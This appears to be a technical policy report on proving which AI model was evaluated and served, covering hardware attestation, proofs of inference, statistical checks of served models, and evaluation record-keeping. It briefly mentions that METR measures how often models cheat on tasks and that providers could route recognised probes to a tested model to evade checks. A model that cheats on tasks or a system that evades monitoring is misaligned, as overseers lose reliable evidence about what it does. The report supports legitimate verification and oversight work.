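Detailed logs are also useful because a repeat test may not be possible. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the length of software tasks that models can complete, using new evaluation software and a revised set of tasks. It covered only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available and others would have needed major changes to the scaffold. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. For the models that METR could not run again, the original logs are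 the only way to check whether the set-up affected the result.

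## Proving which model ran, and checking what is served

Even if an evaluator records a weight hash, the safeguards and every setting of a test, readers may have no evidence that the record is true. For most published results, they have to trust the developer's account.

The developer's word has some value, because employees know the facts and a precise false statement could be exposed later. Scher and Thiergart, who studied how rival governments could check each other, expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews to be effective. A digital signature adds less than it seems to because, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. An honest developer can also be mistaken about which file it deployed.

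Better evidence can come from special hardware or cryptographic proofs, which need the developer's cooperation, or from tests that anyone with an ordinary account can run.

### Hardware attestation, step by step

Hardware attestation lets someone elsewhere find out what is running inside a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Suppose an evaluator wants to know which weights a developer's machine will use in a test:

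1. As the environment starts, the machine hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a register on the chip. The new register value is H(old value ‖ H(component)), so the final value depends on every component and on their order.
2. The software loads the weights, hashes them and adds this hash to the data that the chip will sign.
3. The evaluator sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
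4. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce with a private key that never leaves the hardware.
5. The evaluator checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, checks the nonce, and compares the measurements with the values it expected.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the basic signature as

σ = Sign_sk( H(code), nonce ),

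where sk is the chip's private key. The nonce prevents the developer from replaying a signature from a day when the machine ran the right software.

This basic form covers the code but not the weights. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) notes that attesting a particular model version requires measuring the model itself, which not all deployments do. Without that measurement, the evaluator learns that the right program started, but not which model it loaded.

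A matching software hash is reassuring only if someone independent has read the program's source code, confirmed that the program doesn't load anything it hasn't hashed, such as an adapter, and rebuilt it and got the same hash.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues applied hardware attestation to safety tests in June 2025. They considered a case where a developer won't share its weights, an auditor won't share its test questions, and both use a rented machine that neither trusts.

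The developer may first compress the model so that it fits in the environment. The environment starts from a public software image and creates a new key pair, and the chip signs the public key. After checking that signature, the developer sends the model encrypted so that only this environment can read it. The software compresses the model, hashes both versions and publishes a hardware attestation linking the two hashes. Outsiders can then accept that the compressed file was produced from the original without seeing either.

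For the audit, the developer sends the encrypted model to a new environment, and the auditor sends its encrypted test code and data. The software runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the test code and the model from interfering with the measurements. It then publishes the result with a hardware attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model, test code and data. The result and attestation go into a transparency log, a public record in which nobody can change or delete an entry unnoticed.

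To serve the model, another environment downloads these records and loads the model the developer supplies. If the hash doesn't match, the environment shuts down. Otherwise, a user can send an encrypted prompt and receive an answer with its own hardware attestation, which links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A user who gets a dangerous answer could show this record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

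The design suits evaluation attestations that keep the scores secret. The test code returns a single combined result, so an auditor could write the code to return only "below T" or "not below T". Customers of Model K could then confirm that a particular test produced this verdict on the weights now used to serve them, without learning any scores.

According to the text, the hardware attestation binds the result to the hashes, but in the published pseudocode the chip signs only the hashes, and the software publishes the result separately. Anyone building the system should include the result in the signed data, because otherwise someone could publish a different result next to a genuine signature.

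### What the prototype cost, and why a compressed copy is not enough

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's trusted execution environment. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits per weight, ran it on CPUs instead of GPUs, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering summarization, academic questions (MMLU) and toxic chat. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, while the uncompressed model on a GPU produced 202.

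The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but its prices suggest this understates the cost of the full prototype. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on the GPU, $2.61 on ordinary processors without the enclave, and $5.80 with it. The 21.7 figure matches the cost without the enclave. The full prototype, which includes the enclave, cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

Part of the compressed model's shortfall on MMLU (51.4% against 58.9%) came from answers in the wrong format. When Schnabl and colleagues excluded answers their program couldn't read, the model scored 57.4%.

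They suggest that a developer could serve the full model and use the linked hashes to persuade others that an audit of the compressed copy is a valid approximation. This argument is weak for dangerous capabilities, because the link proves where the compressed copy came from but not that it can do everything the original can. If the copy of Model K falls below threshold T and customers use the original, the result has to carry over to a probably stronger system, as it had to for o1. The audit avoids this problem only if the developer serves the copy that the auditor tested.

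### GPU support since 2025

Hardware limits were the main reason compression was necessary. In mid-2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that NVIDIA's H100 chip supported hardware attestation but could not yet combine several GPUs in one protected system. They expected a production version on suitable GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal price.

A year later, the overhead was much lower. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on a machine with eight B200 chips and encrypted the links between them. With a 229-billion-parameter model, protection reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Badly configured software reduced it by 30 to 40%. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), also reports losses of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter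 one.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but they compared the same machine with protection on and off. They did not test whether the protection resists attack, or measure a model spread over several machines, which the largest models may need. By their figure, eight B200s have about 1.46 TB of usable memory, slightly less than the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3's files. For models that fit on one machine, an evaluator no longer has to use a compressed copy.

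### Public reference manifests

A hardware attestation gives the reader a measurement, but the reader also needs to know what the measurement should be. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, April 2026) proposes a public reference manifest for this purpose. In the paper's setting, a funding agency uses a language model to help score applications. The agency wants to keep the model and its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't game them, and applicants want to know that the agency used the model and rules it had approved.

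Under this design, the agency signs a list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rules, prompt template and software. It publishes the list in a transparency log when it adopts the policy, so it can't later pretend that it had approved something else. The environment signs a record of each scored application, and an auditor with this record can check:

- that the hardware signature is genuine;
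- that the measurements match the manifest;
- that nobody changed the scores after the model produced them;
- that the file the applicant submitted is the one that the agency processed;
- that the timestamp comes before any dispute.

Bicakci did not build a prototype, but the idea transfers easily to safety tests. Model K's evaluator could publish a manifest listing the tested weights, system prompt and classifiers, and customers could compare it with hardware attestations from the released product. If the manifest gave a separate hash for each component, customers could see, for example, that the system prompt had changed but the weights had not. Someone would still have to judge whether the change was material.

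Bicakci warns of a conflict of interest if the agency that uses the model also maintains the manifest, and would prefer an independent body, such as a regulator, to maintain it. AI developers would have the same conflict, because if a developer could add hashes to the approved list by itself, every update would appear to match.

Sokolov tested the checking procedure on an emulated security chip. One of its registers held a stand-in for a model's hash, and the chip signed its registers together with a nonce and a hash of an AI agent's recorded outcome. The procedure accepted the correct combination, flagged a mismatch after Sokolov changed the stand-in hash, and treated a replayed old signature as expired. It also rejected a forged outcome presented with a genuine signature, because the chip had signed the hash of the original outcome. The pseudocode for Attestable Audits lacks this protection.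 The test shows that the steps work together, but an emulated chip provides no real security, and Sokolov did not measure an actual model file.

### Proving the computation itself

A hardware attestation shows what a machine loaded. A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a particular answer follows from particular weights, without relying on a chip maker. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes the general form. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights W. It then proves, for a prompt x and an answer y, that

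y = F(W, x, r),

where F is the model's computation and r is a random seed that the developer did not choose. Anyone with the commitment, prompt, answer and proof can check this without the weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it also reveals nothing else about the weights.

The verifier can avoid repeating the whole computation by checking equations at random points. For example, to check a claimed matrix product C = AB, the verifier can choose a random vector v and compare Cv with A(Bv). This takes far less work than multiplying A by B, and if C is wrong, the two sides almost always differ. Proofs of inference use related methods to check an entire model, and can do so even when the verifier never sees the matrices.

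Such proofs became much more practical during 2026. In February, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, still described them as infeasible for large models. On 2 November, Anthropic announced a working prototype called FlashProve. In *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, Anthropic (2026) writes that FlashProve could guard against a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, and against an attacker who alters answers on their way to the user. Solberg's system, Sable, appeared the same month.

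| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters (about 16 billion used per token) | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB per request | About 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B |
| Time compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| What a proof covers | By default, one token: the most likely next one | The whole answer, including random choices and where it stops |

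The FlashProve details come from Solberg's comparison, except for the overhead, which comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The two overheads have different baselines. According to Song, FlashProve's overhead is relative to the time a fast commercial set-up takes to read a prompt, while Solberg compares Sable with the same tokens on its own serving software.

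Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, which costs about 6.4 cents. Proving 500 answers of that length would cost about $32, which an evaluator could easily afford for a question-and-answer test. Long agent tests would be harder, because Solberg's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens.

Proving every answer to every customer would be far more expensive, since the computing bill would grow by a factor of 40 or more. But customers could ask for proofs of a random sample. If 10% of answers come from the wrong model and customers choose 50 answers after receiving them, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrong answer is

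1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995.

The developer would have to be able to prove any answer on request, and a missing proof would have to count as a failure.

Song samples parts of the computation within each answer instead. This takes less computation, but at the default settings a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer without violating the guarantee. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the computation needed rises roughly in proportion.

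### The model in the proof and the model in the product

FlashProve and Sable prove that a version of the model using only whole numbers ran. Ordinary serving software uses rounded decimals, so the two versions sometimes produce different tokens. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

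Benchmark scores changed less, with the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models staying within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. The whole-number version is still a separate system with its own hash, so an evaluator should test it directly if customers will use it. If the developer serves the ordinary version but produces proofs for the whole-number version, the proofs do not cover the model customers are using.

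If the model is closed, the proof also has to hide its weights. Solberg estimates that Sable would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable is meant for open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights, but it does not check random sampling, and it would accept an answer that the provider cut short as a complete, shorter answer.

*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on an AI verification workshop, considers it technically tractable to prove which version of a model is running with current methods. It says this would help developers themselves detect tampering by insiders.

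A verifier that already has the weights can use a check that needs much less computation. With *TOPLOC*, the host sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity, and the verifier compares it with the activity of its own copy. In *TOPLOC*'s own tests, the method detected changes to the model, prompt or number precision without any errors. It could work for anyone checking an open-weight model, or for a government institute with a copy of a closed one, but not for ordinary customers of a closed model.

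### Limits of these methods

Hardware attestation requires trust in the chip maker. Anyone who obtained its signing keys could produce convincing signatures for a machine that never ran the model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which signature to believe. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, because one compromised chip would be enough to expose the weights or the test questions.

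Cloud customers usually rely on a trusted execution environment to protect them from the company that owns the machine. Physical attacks are a particular concern in a safety test because the owner may be the developer, which has a motive to cheat and unlimited time alone with the hardware. Researchers have broken these environments through side channels (signals such as timing that reveal secrets), malicious interrupts and manipulated memory. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states. An evaluator could reduce the risk by running the test in a data center that the developer doesn't control.

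Cryptographic proofs avoid the dependence on hardware, but they still depend on software. Solberg reports that the proof checker Lean has verified FlashProve's protocol, but that the program implementing it has only been through ordinary testing. A bug in that program could let a false proof through.

Sokolov explains that a signature can show which system produced an answer, but a model that samples its words at random may answer differently next time. To reproduce the answer exactly, a verifier would need the weights, the state of the random number generator and the same numerical software. An evaluator should therefore have the chip sign the answers during the test rather than rely on regenerating them later.

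Neither hardware attestation nor a proof of inference shows that the test was good. Bicakci makes this point about grant scoring, where a poor model applied consistently would still produce valid signatures. A safety test that uses a weak scaffold or allows too few tokens could likewise pass both checks. Hardware attestation also covers only the components that someone chose to measure. If a classifier or router runs on another machine, the signature on the model's answer doesn't cover it.

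### Checking a served model from outside

Customers who can't get the developer's help can compare the product's answers with known answers from the tested model. Most models give varied answers to the same question, so a single answer is rarely informative, but how often each answer appears forms a kind of profile.

Suppose an evaluator asks Model K 100 times in March to name a color in one word, and a customer sends the product the same prompt 100 times in April.

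| Answer | Tested model, March | Product, April | Expected in each if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 60 | 45 | 52.5 |
| Green | 25 | 30 | 27.5 |
| Red | 15 | 25 | 20 |

A chi-squared test measures how far the counts O are from the expected counts E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E ≈ 5.1.

With three possible answers, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance is e^(−χ²/2), or about 0.08, which is weak evidence of a change. If each side had collected 400 answers in the same proportions, χ² would be about 20.4 and the probability about 0.00004, so the customer could be confident that something had changed.

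*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses this test to check relays, which are services that resell access to other companies' models. It compares the answers to many prompts, called probes, and combines the results. Combining them is necessary because a customer who runs 20 tests and raises an alarm whenever one falls below 0.05 would often raise it by chance. The paper uses the Cauchy combination test, which turns n probabilities p₁, …, pₙ into

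T = (1/n) Σ tan( (0.5 − pᵢ)π ).

A large T is evidence of a change. If one of 20 probes gives 0.00004 and the others all give 0.5, the combined probability is about 0.0008, so one strongly affected probe is enough to flag a change.

### Designs and error rates

Ristea and Mavroudis describe earlier methods, which were designed for different tasks. LLMmap sends eight carefully chosen queries and identifies which of 42 model versions answered, with more than 95% accuracy. It would probably detect a host substituting a completely different model, but a lightly updated version of the right model might not be on the list. Model Equality Testing, by Gao and colleagues, compares a service's answers with a reference sample, as in the example with colors. Cai and colleagues examined statistical tests of this kind against providers that try to hide a substitution, and concluded that software-only methods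 are unreliable when the substitution is subtle.

A provider can make a substitution harder to find by applying it to only some requests. If Model K's provider sent one request in ten to the other model, the difference in the color counts would shrink to a tenth. The customer would need about 100 times as many answers, or roughly 40,000 from each side, for equally strong evidence.

Longer answers contain much more information than a single word. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examines how likely the returned text would be under the expected model. It reports detecting a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, a few cents in fees and a few minutes of GPU time. The test met its standard for false alarms on all 26 honest services tested, which is encouraging but compatible with missing it on up to about 11% of honest services. The method scores the text locally, so it suits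 open-weight models better than closed ones.

False alarms are a serious problem because honest services vary. A test sensitive enough to find a tiny change in the weights may also flag a new processor that rounds differently. Ristea and Mavroudis studied OpenAI's fingerprint field and found frequent changes under fixed model names. They warn that existing methods were not designed to tolerate so much variation. Mei and colleagues address this by testing whether the answers fit any of several legitimate ways to serve the model.

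A detected change may also be irrelevant to the attestation. The customer can infer from a new profile of colors that the evidence from March may no longer apply, but not whether Model K has become better at virology.

### Why matching answers do not prove identity

A behavioral test can examine only the prompts the tester sends. Any system that gives the right proportions of answers to those prompts will pass, whatever it does with others. This matters even when nobody is cheating, because a developer could weaken Model K's biology classifier without changing the model's answers to questions about colors.

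A provider that expects the test can send the probes to the model the evaluator tested and everything else to another model, if it can recognize the probes. It could also train the other model to imitate the tested one on likely probes. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no probe-based method can defeat a provider that has optimized against it, even if the tester can send unlimited queries.

Testers can make probes harder to recognize by writing new ones, keeping them secret until use, and sending them from different accounts and places among ordinary requests. Using a method like the Cauchy test to combine probe results also helps when the provider recognizes most probes but misses a few. These measures make cheating harder, since the provider has to keep the original model running and filter its traffic, but they cannot prove that no cheating occurred.

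A clear mismatch is much stronger evidence than a match. Once the tester has ruled out chance and differences in settings, a mismatch shows that the system changed. A match shows only that the tester found no change with the probes used, and it is stronger evidence if the test had enough samples to detect the changes that matter.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the verifier must trust | Before release | After release |
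|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement | The developer's honesty and records | The developer says which system the evaluator tested | The developer says whether the product is the same |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, the machine's physical security and whoever checked the software | Ties the test to weights with a known hash | Ties each signed answer to weights with that hash |
| Proof of inference | The mathematics and the software that checks it | Ties each proved answer to committed weights | Does the same for any answer the developer proves |
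| Behavioral test | The reference answers, and that the provider did not recognize the probes | Provides reference answers for later comparison | Can reveal a change but cannot rule one out |

The methods also work well together. While testing Model K in March, the evaluator could collect and keep 400 answers to each of 20 harmless prompts. These 8,000 short answers would reveal nothing about the secret results. Starting in April, the evaluator could cheaply send the same prompts to the product every month. If the answers stopped matching, it could ask the developer for an explanation and a hardware attestation. With this approach, METR might have been able to discover that the released o1 was not the checkpoint it had tested, instead of depending on OpenAI to tell it.

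The reference answers have to come from the version intended for release, with the same system prompt and settings as the product. If the evaluator tested only a helpful-only variant or an early checkpoint, the answers will probably differ from the product's on the day of release, and the comparison can't show whether the developer has changed anything else.

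## The identification record an attestation should carry

An identification record is a short form, attached to the attestation, that lists what the evaluator tested and who vouches for each entry. Hardware signatures, proofs and repeat tests each give evidence about part of a system, so readers need that evidence in one place. They also need to know which entries rest only on somebody's word.

### A record for Model K

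Suppose that Model K's evaluator tested a helpful-only variant in March, on machines that supported hardware attestation, before the developer had released anything. The record could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who vouches for it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal checkpoint name | `k-rc2-ho` | Developer stated it | Public |
| Date saved | 2026-03-05, 14:20 UTC | Developer stated it | Public |
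| Weight hash | SHA-256 Merkle root of the weight files | Hardware signed it; evaluator checked the signature | Salted commitment public; hash for a regulator |
| Training variant | Helpful-only, trained from `k-rc2` | Developer stated it; evaluator saw no refusals on the scored tasks | Variant public; training details for a regulator |
| Safeguards | Biology classifier 7.2 and cyber classifier 4.0, both off; no fallback model | Developer stated it; evaluator saw no blocked or rerouted requests | Public |
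| Scaffold and settings | Evaluator's scaffold at a given Git commit; command line but no web; high effort; 10 million tokens per task | Evaluator saw it | Settings public; prompts and tasks committed to |
| Access route | API, through a private connection for evaluators | Evaluator saw it | Public |
| Test dates | 9 to 20 March 2026 | Evaluator saw it | Public |
| Relation to released system | Unknown; developer plans to release `k-rc2` | Developer stated it | Public |

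With ordinary API access, the evaluator would have to write "developer stated it" beside the hash too.

The last field has three possible values: identical to the released system, derived by named steps, or unknown. In March the evaluator can only enter "unknown", since no released system exists. The developer's plan to release `k-rc2` is worth recording, but training may continue and the plan may change.

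### What evaluators already report

SecureBio published much of this information in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It had access to two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter off. It ran its question-and-answer tests on the later checkpoint at the "xhigh" reasoning setting. For one set of agent tasks, it used the ReAct scaffold from Inspect AI, an open-source testing toolkit, and gave the model Python, a command line and specialist biology tools.

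The safeguards entry prevented a misleading comparison. On 542 prompts that test which biology requests a model refuses, the later checkpoint refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4's figure included the effect of its classifiers, so SecureBio wrote that "no clear conclusion can be drawn" about refusals in deployment.

SecureBio calls the later system "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2". The label appears to be its own, so a reader can't match it to OpenAI's files or tell whether OpenAI released that checkpoint. OpenAI's internal name for the checkpoint would help with both. SecureBio's biologists also spent about 22 hours conversing with the two checkpoints, so some findings concern both systems and others only one. An evaluator in this position should fill in one record per system and link each result to the record of every system it concerns.

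Dates can also be ambiguous. McCaslin and colleagues offer sample wording for an imaginary model, Apex 2.7, with a time stamp for each tested version. The near-final version is dated 1/11/2024, which could mean 1 November or 11 January, because one of the example's other dates puts the day first and another puts the month first. Writing the year first, as in the Model K record, avoids this.

### Why each entry needs a named source

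A developer can be wrong about its own safeguards. *The Next Web* reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that this gap in filtering lasted eleven months, until April 2026. A statement during that time that Anthropic's models ran with biology classifiers would have been false for the contractors' traffic, so the record needs to include the access route as well as the safeguards. The evaluator should also send a few requests that the classifier ought to block, and record the results.

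The scaffold entry should mention any help from the developer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold and access to the model's raw chain of thought. METR thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A commitment to the prompts would let a regulator check later whether two cheating rates were measured with the same prompts.

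If the developer's servers alter the evaluator's prompts, a hash of the prompts as sent won't match the text the model read. Bicakci addresses a similar problem in grant scoring, where software cleans each application before the model reads it. The signed record includes hashes of both the original and the cleaned document. An evaluator could likewise also ask for a hash of the text that reached the model.

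METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on evidence that its readers cannot see, namely five passages that Anthropic had redacted from its public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where this evidence had influenced its conclusions. The "who vouches" column likewise marks where the identification of the model and configuration depends on evidence that readers cannot see.

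### What rules and standards ask for

The reporting standard STREAM calls for the tested version most directly, but it is voluntary and covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. The EU's code of practice has more legal weight. It is also voluntary, but the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a way to show compliance with the AI Act, whose obligations are binding. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and Moonshot AI are not listed as signatories. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

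The chapter requires a developer to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, by the time it releases a model. The text of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) compares with STREAM as follows:

| | STREAM | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Tested version | "which version(s) of the model were tested" | The versions on the market or in use, and how scores compare "across the model versions" |
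| Safeguards | Those "active during evaluations" | "all safety mitigations implemented" |
| Relation to release | Whether a tested version is identical to the deployed one; if none is, full credit requires an estimate of the difference in capability | No general question, but a justification if the developer calls the model "similarly safe or safer" |

The code's list of contents for the Model Report includes neither a checkpoint name nor a weight hash. According to its glossary, there "may be many different versions of the same model", and "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk. A developer could therefore report a result for "the model" in good faith without identifying which file produced it.

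The code has stronger requirements for later changes. A developer must update its report if further post-training, new tools or more computation have materially changed what the model can do. If it made the change deliberately, it must finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. Each update includes a version number, a date and an explanation. The AI Office sees the report with only the redactions that national security law requires, but the public gets at most a summary.

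State laws in the US are less specific. Besides the rule on substantial modifications that Ristea and Mavroudis describe, California's SB 53 requires transparency reports that summarise a large developer's risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. The required contents do not include the tested checkpoint. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate the procedure, which is hard to do without knowing the tested version. The governor signed the act that December, with agreed amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Neither law appears to require a statement of how the tested version relates to the released one.

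Model reports in 2025 fell short of the STREAM standard. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, which was published after all three. None of the three reports fully described how the developer had drawn out the model's abilities.

They also found that a change in answer format could hide an improvement. In OpenAI's report, o3 and o1 both scored 59% on a virology exam with one correct choice per question. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires finding every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The settings field should therefore specify the answer format.

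### Exact artifact or model family

If an attestation covers one exact artifact, anyone with the right access can check whether a system matches it. But the artifact may soon go out of use. METR published its statement about GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and ChatGPT users received a new version on 6 August. An attestation limited to the June checkpoint would have covered ChatGPT for 41 days at most.

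An attestation for a model family lasts longer than one for an exact model, and it sometimes fits the evidence better. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol rested partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which a minor update would hardly affect. But someone must decide which later models belong to the family. The developer knows most about them but benefits from including them. A customer has no file or number to check, so they have to trust somebody's judgement.

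Exact binding also makes it easy for developers to evade bad results. If an evaluator finds that one checkpoint is dangerous, the developer can save a slightly different one and truthfully say that the finding doesn't cover it. So although a reassuring result should cover only the tested system until someone shows that it extends further, an alarming one should also cover closely related systems until someone shows that the problem is gone. Anthropic had the burden of showing this for Claude Opus 4 after Apollo Research advised against deploying an early checkpoint.

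### A separate statement of equivalence

Evaluators can combine the two approaches. The record identifies the tested system exactly and never changes. When the developer releases or updates a product, a separate signed statement explains why the result still applies. It should contain:

1. identifiers for both the tested system and the product;
2. the steps that separate them, such as compression or further training;
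3. the specific finding that carries over;
4. the evidence, with test results where possible;
5. the conditions under which the statement lapses.

The developer should sign the list of steps, which only it knows, and the evaluator should sign the comparison.

The EU code already contains something similar. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that either went through the full assessment or was on the market before the code appeared. The developer must foresee no materially different way for harm to occur and know of no difference likely to increase the risk materially. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, except by a negligible margin or by small gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the developer must account for measurement error.

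These conditions are sensible, but the developer decides whether it meets them, and meeting them removes several outside checks. The developer no longer has to arrange an independent evaluation before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report or, after release, give independent evaluators free access to the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Outsiders therefore lose the access they need to check the claim of equivalence, though the AI Office still receives the developer's justification. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, called the idea of safer models "a pretty broad ranging clause".

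STREAM is also lenient about evidence. It suggests running both versions on a benchmark that neither has mastered, but accepts a brief written description instead. A description may be enough when a model scored far below a threshold, but not when it scored near one, partly because intuitions about variants can be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 with safety training outscored the version without it on two chemical and biological tests.

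For Model K, the evaluator can repeat the comparison on 400 harmless tasks for each new version. If the variant solved 40 of the 100 dangerous tasks and T is 50, a version stays below T as long as its plausible lead over the variant is less than 10 points:

| Version | Solved where the variant failed | Failed where the variant succeeded | Lead in points (95% interval) | Highest plausible dangerous score |
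|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 28 | 20 | 2 (−1.4 to 5.4) | 45.4 |
| June | 44 | 20 | 6 (2.1 to 9.9) | 49.9 |
| September | 56 | 20 | 9 (4.8 to 13.2) | 53.2 |

The result carries over to the April and June versions but not to the September version, so the evaluator has to repeat the dangerous test in September. A cautious evaluator would already repeat it in June, when the margin is only 0.1 points. No version improved by more than 4 points on the one before, so a developer that compared only neighbouring versions might have called every update minor.

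Publishing the 10-point limit would reveal the secret score. The evaluator could instead publish only its verdict on each version and show the figures to a regulator. It could also announce a stricter limit, such as accepting only versions whose plausible lead was below 8 points. Readers would then learn that the variant scored no more than 42, but not its exact score.

### Cost, release speed and trade secrets

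The record should take little work to produce. The developer or evaluator already has the facts it needs, hashing takes minutes, and STREAM comes with a three-page template. Companies may still object to the extra paperwork. While the EU code was in draft, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called for "more outcome-oriented and less prescriptive Measures".

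Equivalence tests cost more because someone has to run them for each version. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the EU chapter's lead drafters say they assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Those companies can afford to run a few hundred harmless tasks per update. But the drafters also warned that the AI Act's computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and the cost would be harder for smaller developers to bear.

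Release speed is a more serious problem, because developers update products every few weeks and a full test may take longer. But an identification record doesn't have to delay a release. The developer can ship the update with its relation to the tested system marked "unknown", and customers who need the assurance can stay on the earlier version while it remains available. Some customers will ignore the label, and a developer could leave it there indefinitely, so regulators could set a deadline for replacing it. The EU code is stricter about material changes, though the AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one on time.

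Trade secrecy mainly affects the checkpoint's name, the training steps and the weight hash. A code name can replace the internal name until release, and a salted commitment can replace the hash. The public version could give only a category for the training steps, such as "further training on tool use", while a regulator receives the details.

There are precedents for showing an outsider what the public can't see. Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the text it had redacted from its pilot report on sabotage risk and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. It also planned to show some outside reviewers the redacted parts of its report on Claude Opus 4.6.

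These arrangements still depend on the developer's consent. METR said that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol statement did not change its conclusions or tone, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. The evaluator and developer should therefore agree before testing begins on which fields will be public. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes the result could declare the checkpoint's name confidential, and readers couldn't tell which model the finding applies to.

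### The March sentence as a bound claim

To bind the original sentence, "Model K does not reach threshold T," to one system, the evaluator needs an identifier that always refers to that system. A hash of the public part of the record works well, because the commitments inside it also fix the secret entries.

The claim stays bound only while the tested weights exist. The EU code's ten-year retention rule covers documentation, such as descriptions of the evaluations, and doesn't mention the weights, so the developer should promise separately to keep them. A regulator can then identify the tested system directly. Customers can't open the commitments and need a statement of equivalence to connect the finding to their product. The rewritten attestation could read:

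> Between 9 and 20 March 2026, we tested the system described in record `7c1e…a94f`, and it did not reach threshold T. The system was a helpful-only variant of Model K (the developer's name for the variant is `k-rc2-ho`), running without external classifiers. The developer has promised to keep the variant's weights until March 2031, and a regulator can identify those weights by opening the commitments in the record. This finding applies to a released version of Model K only if a signed statement of equivalence names both that version and this record.
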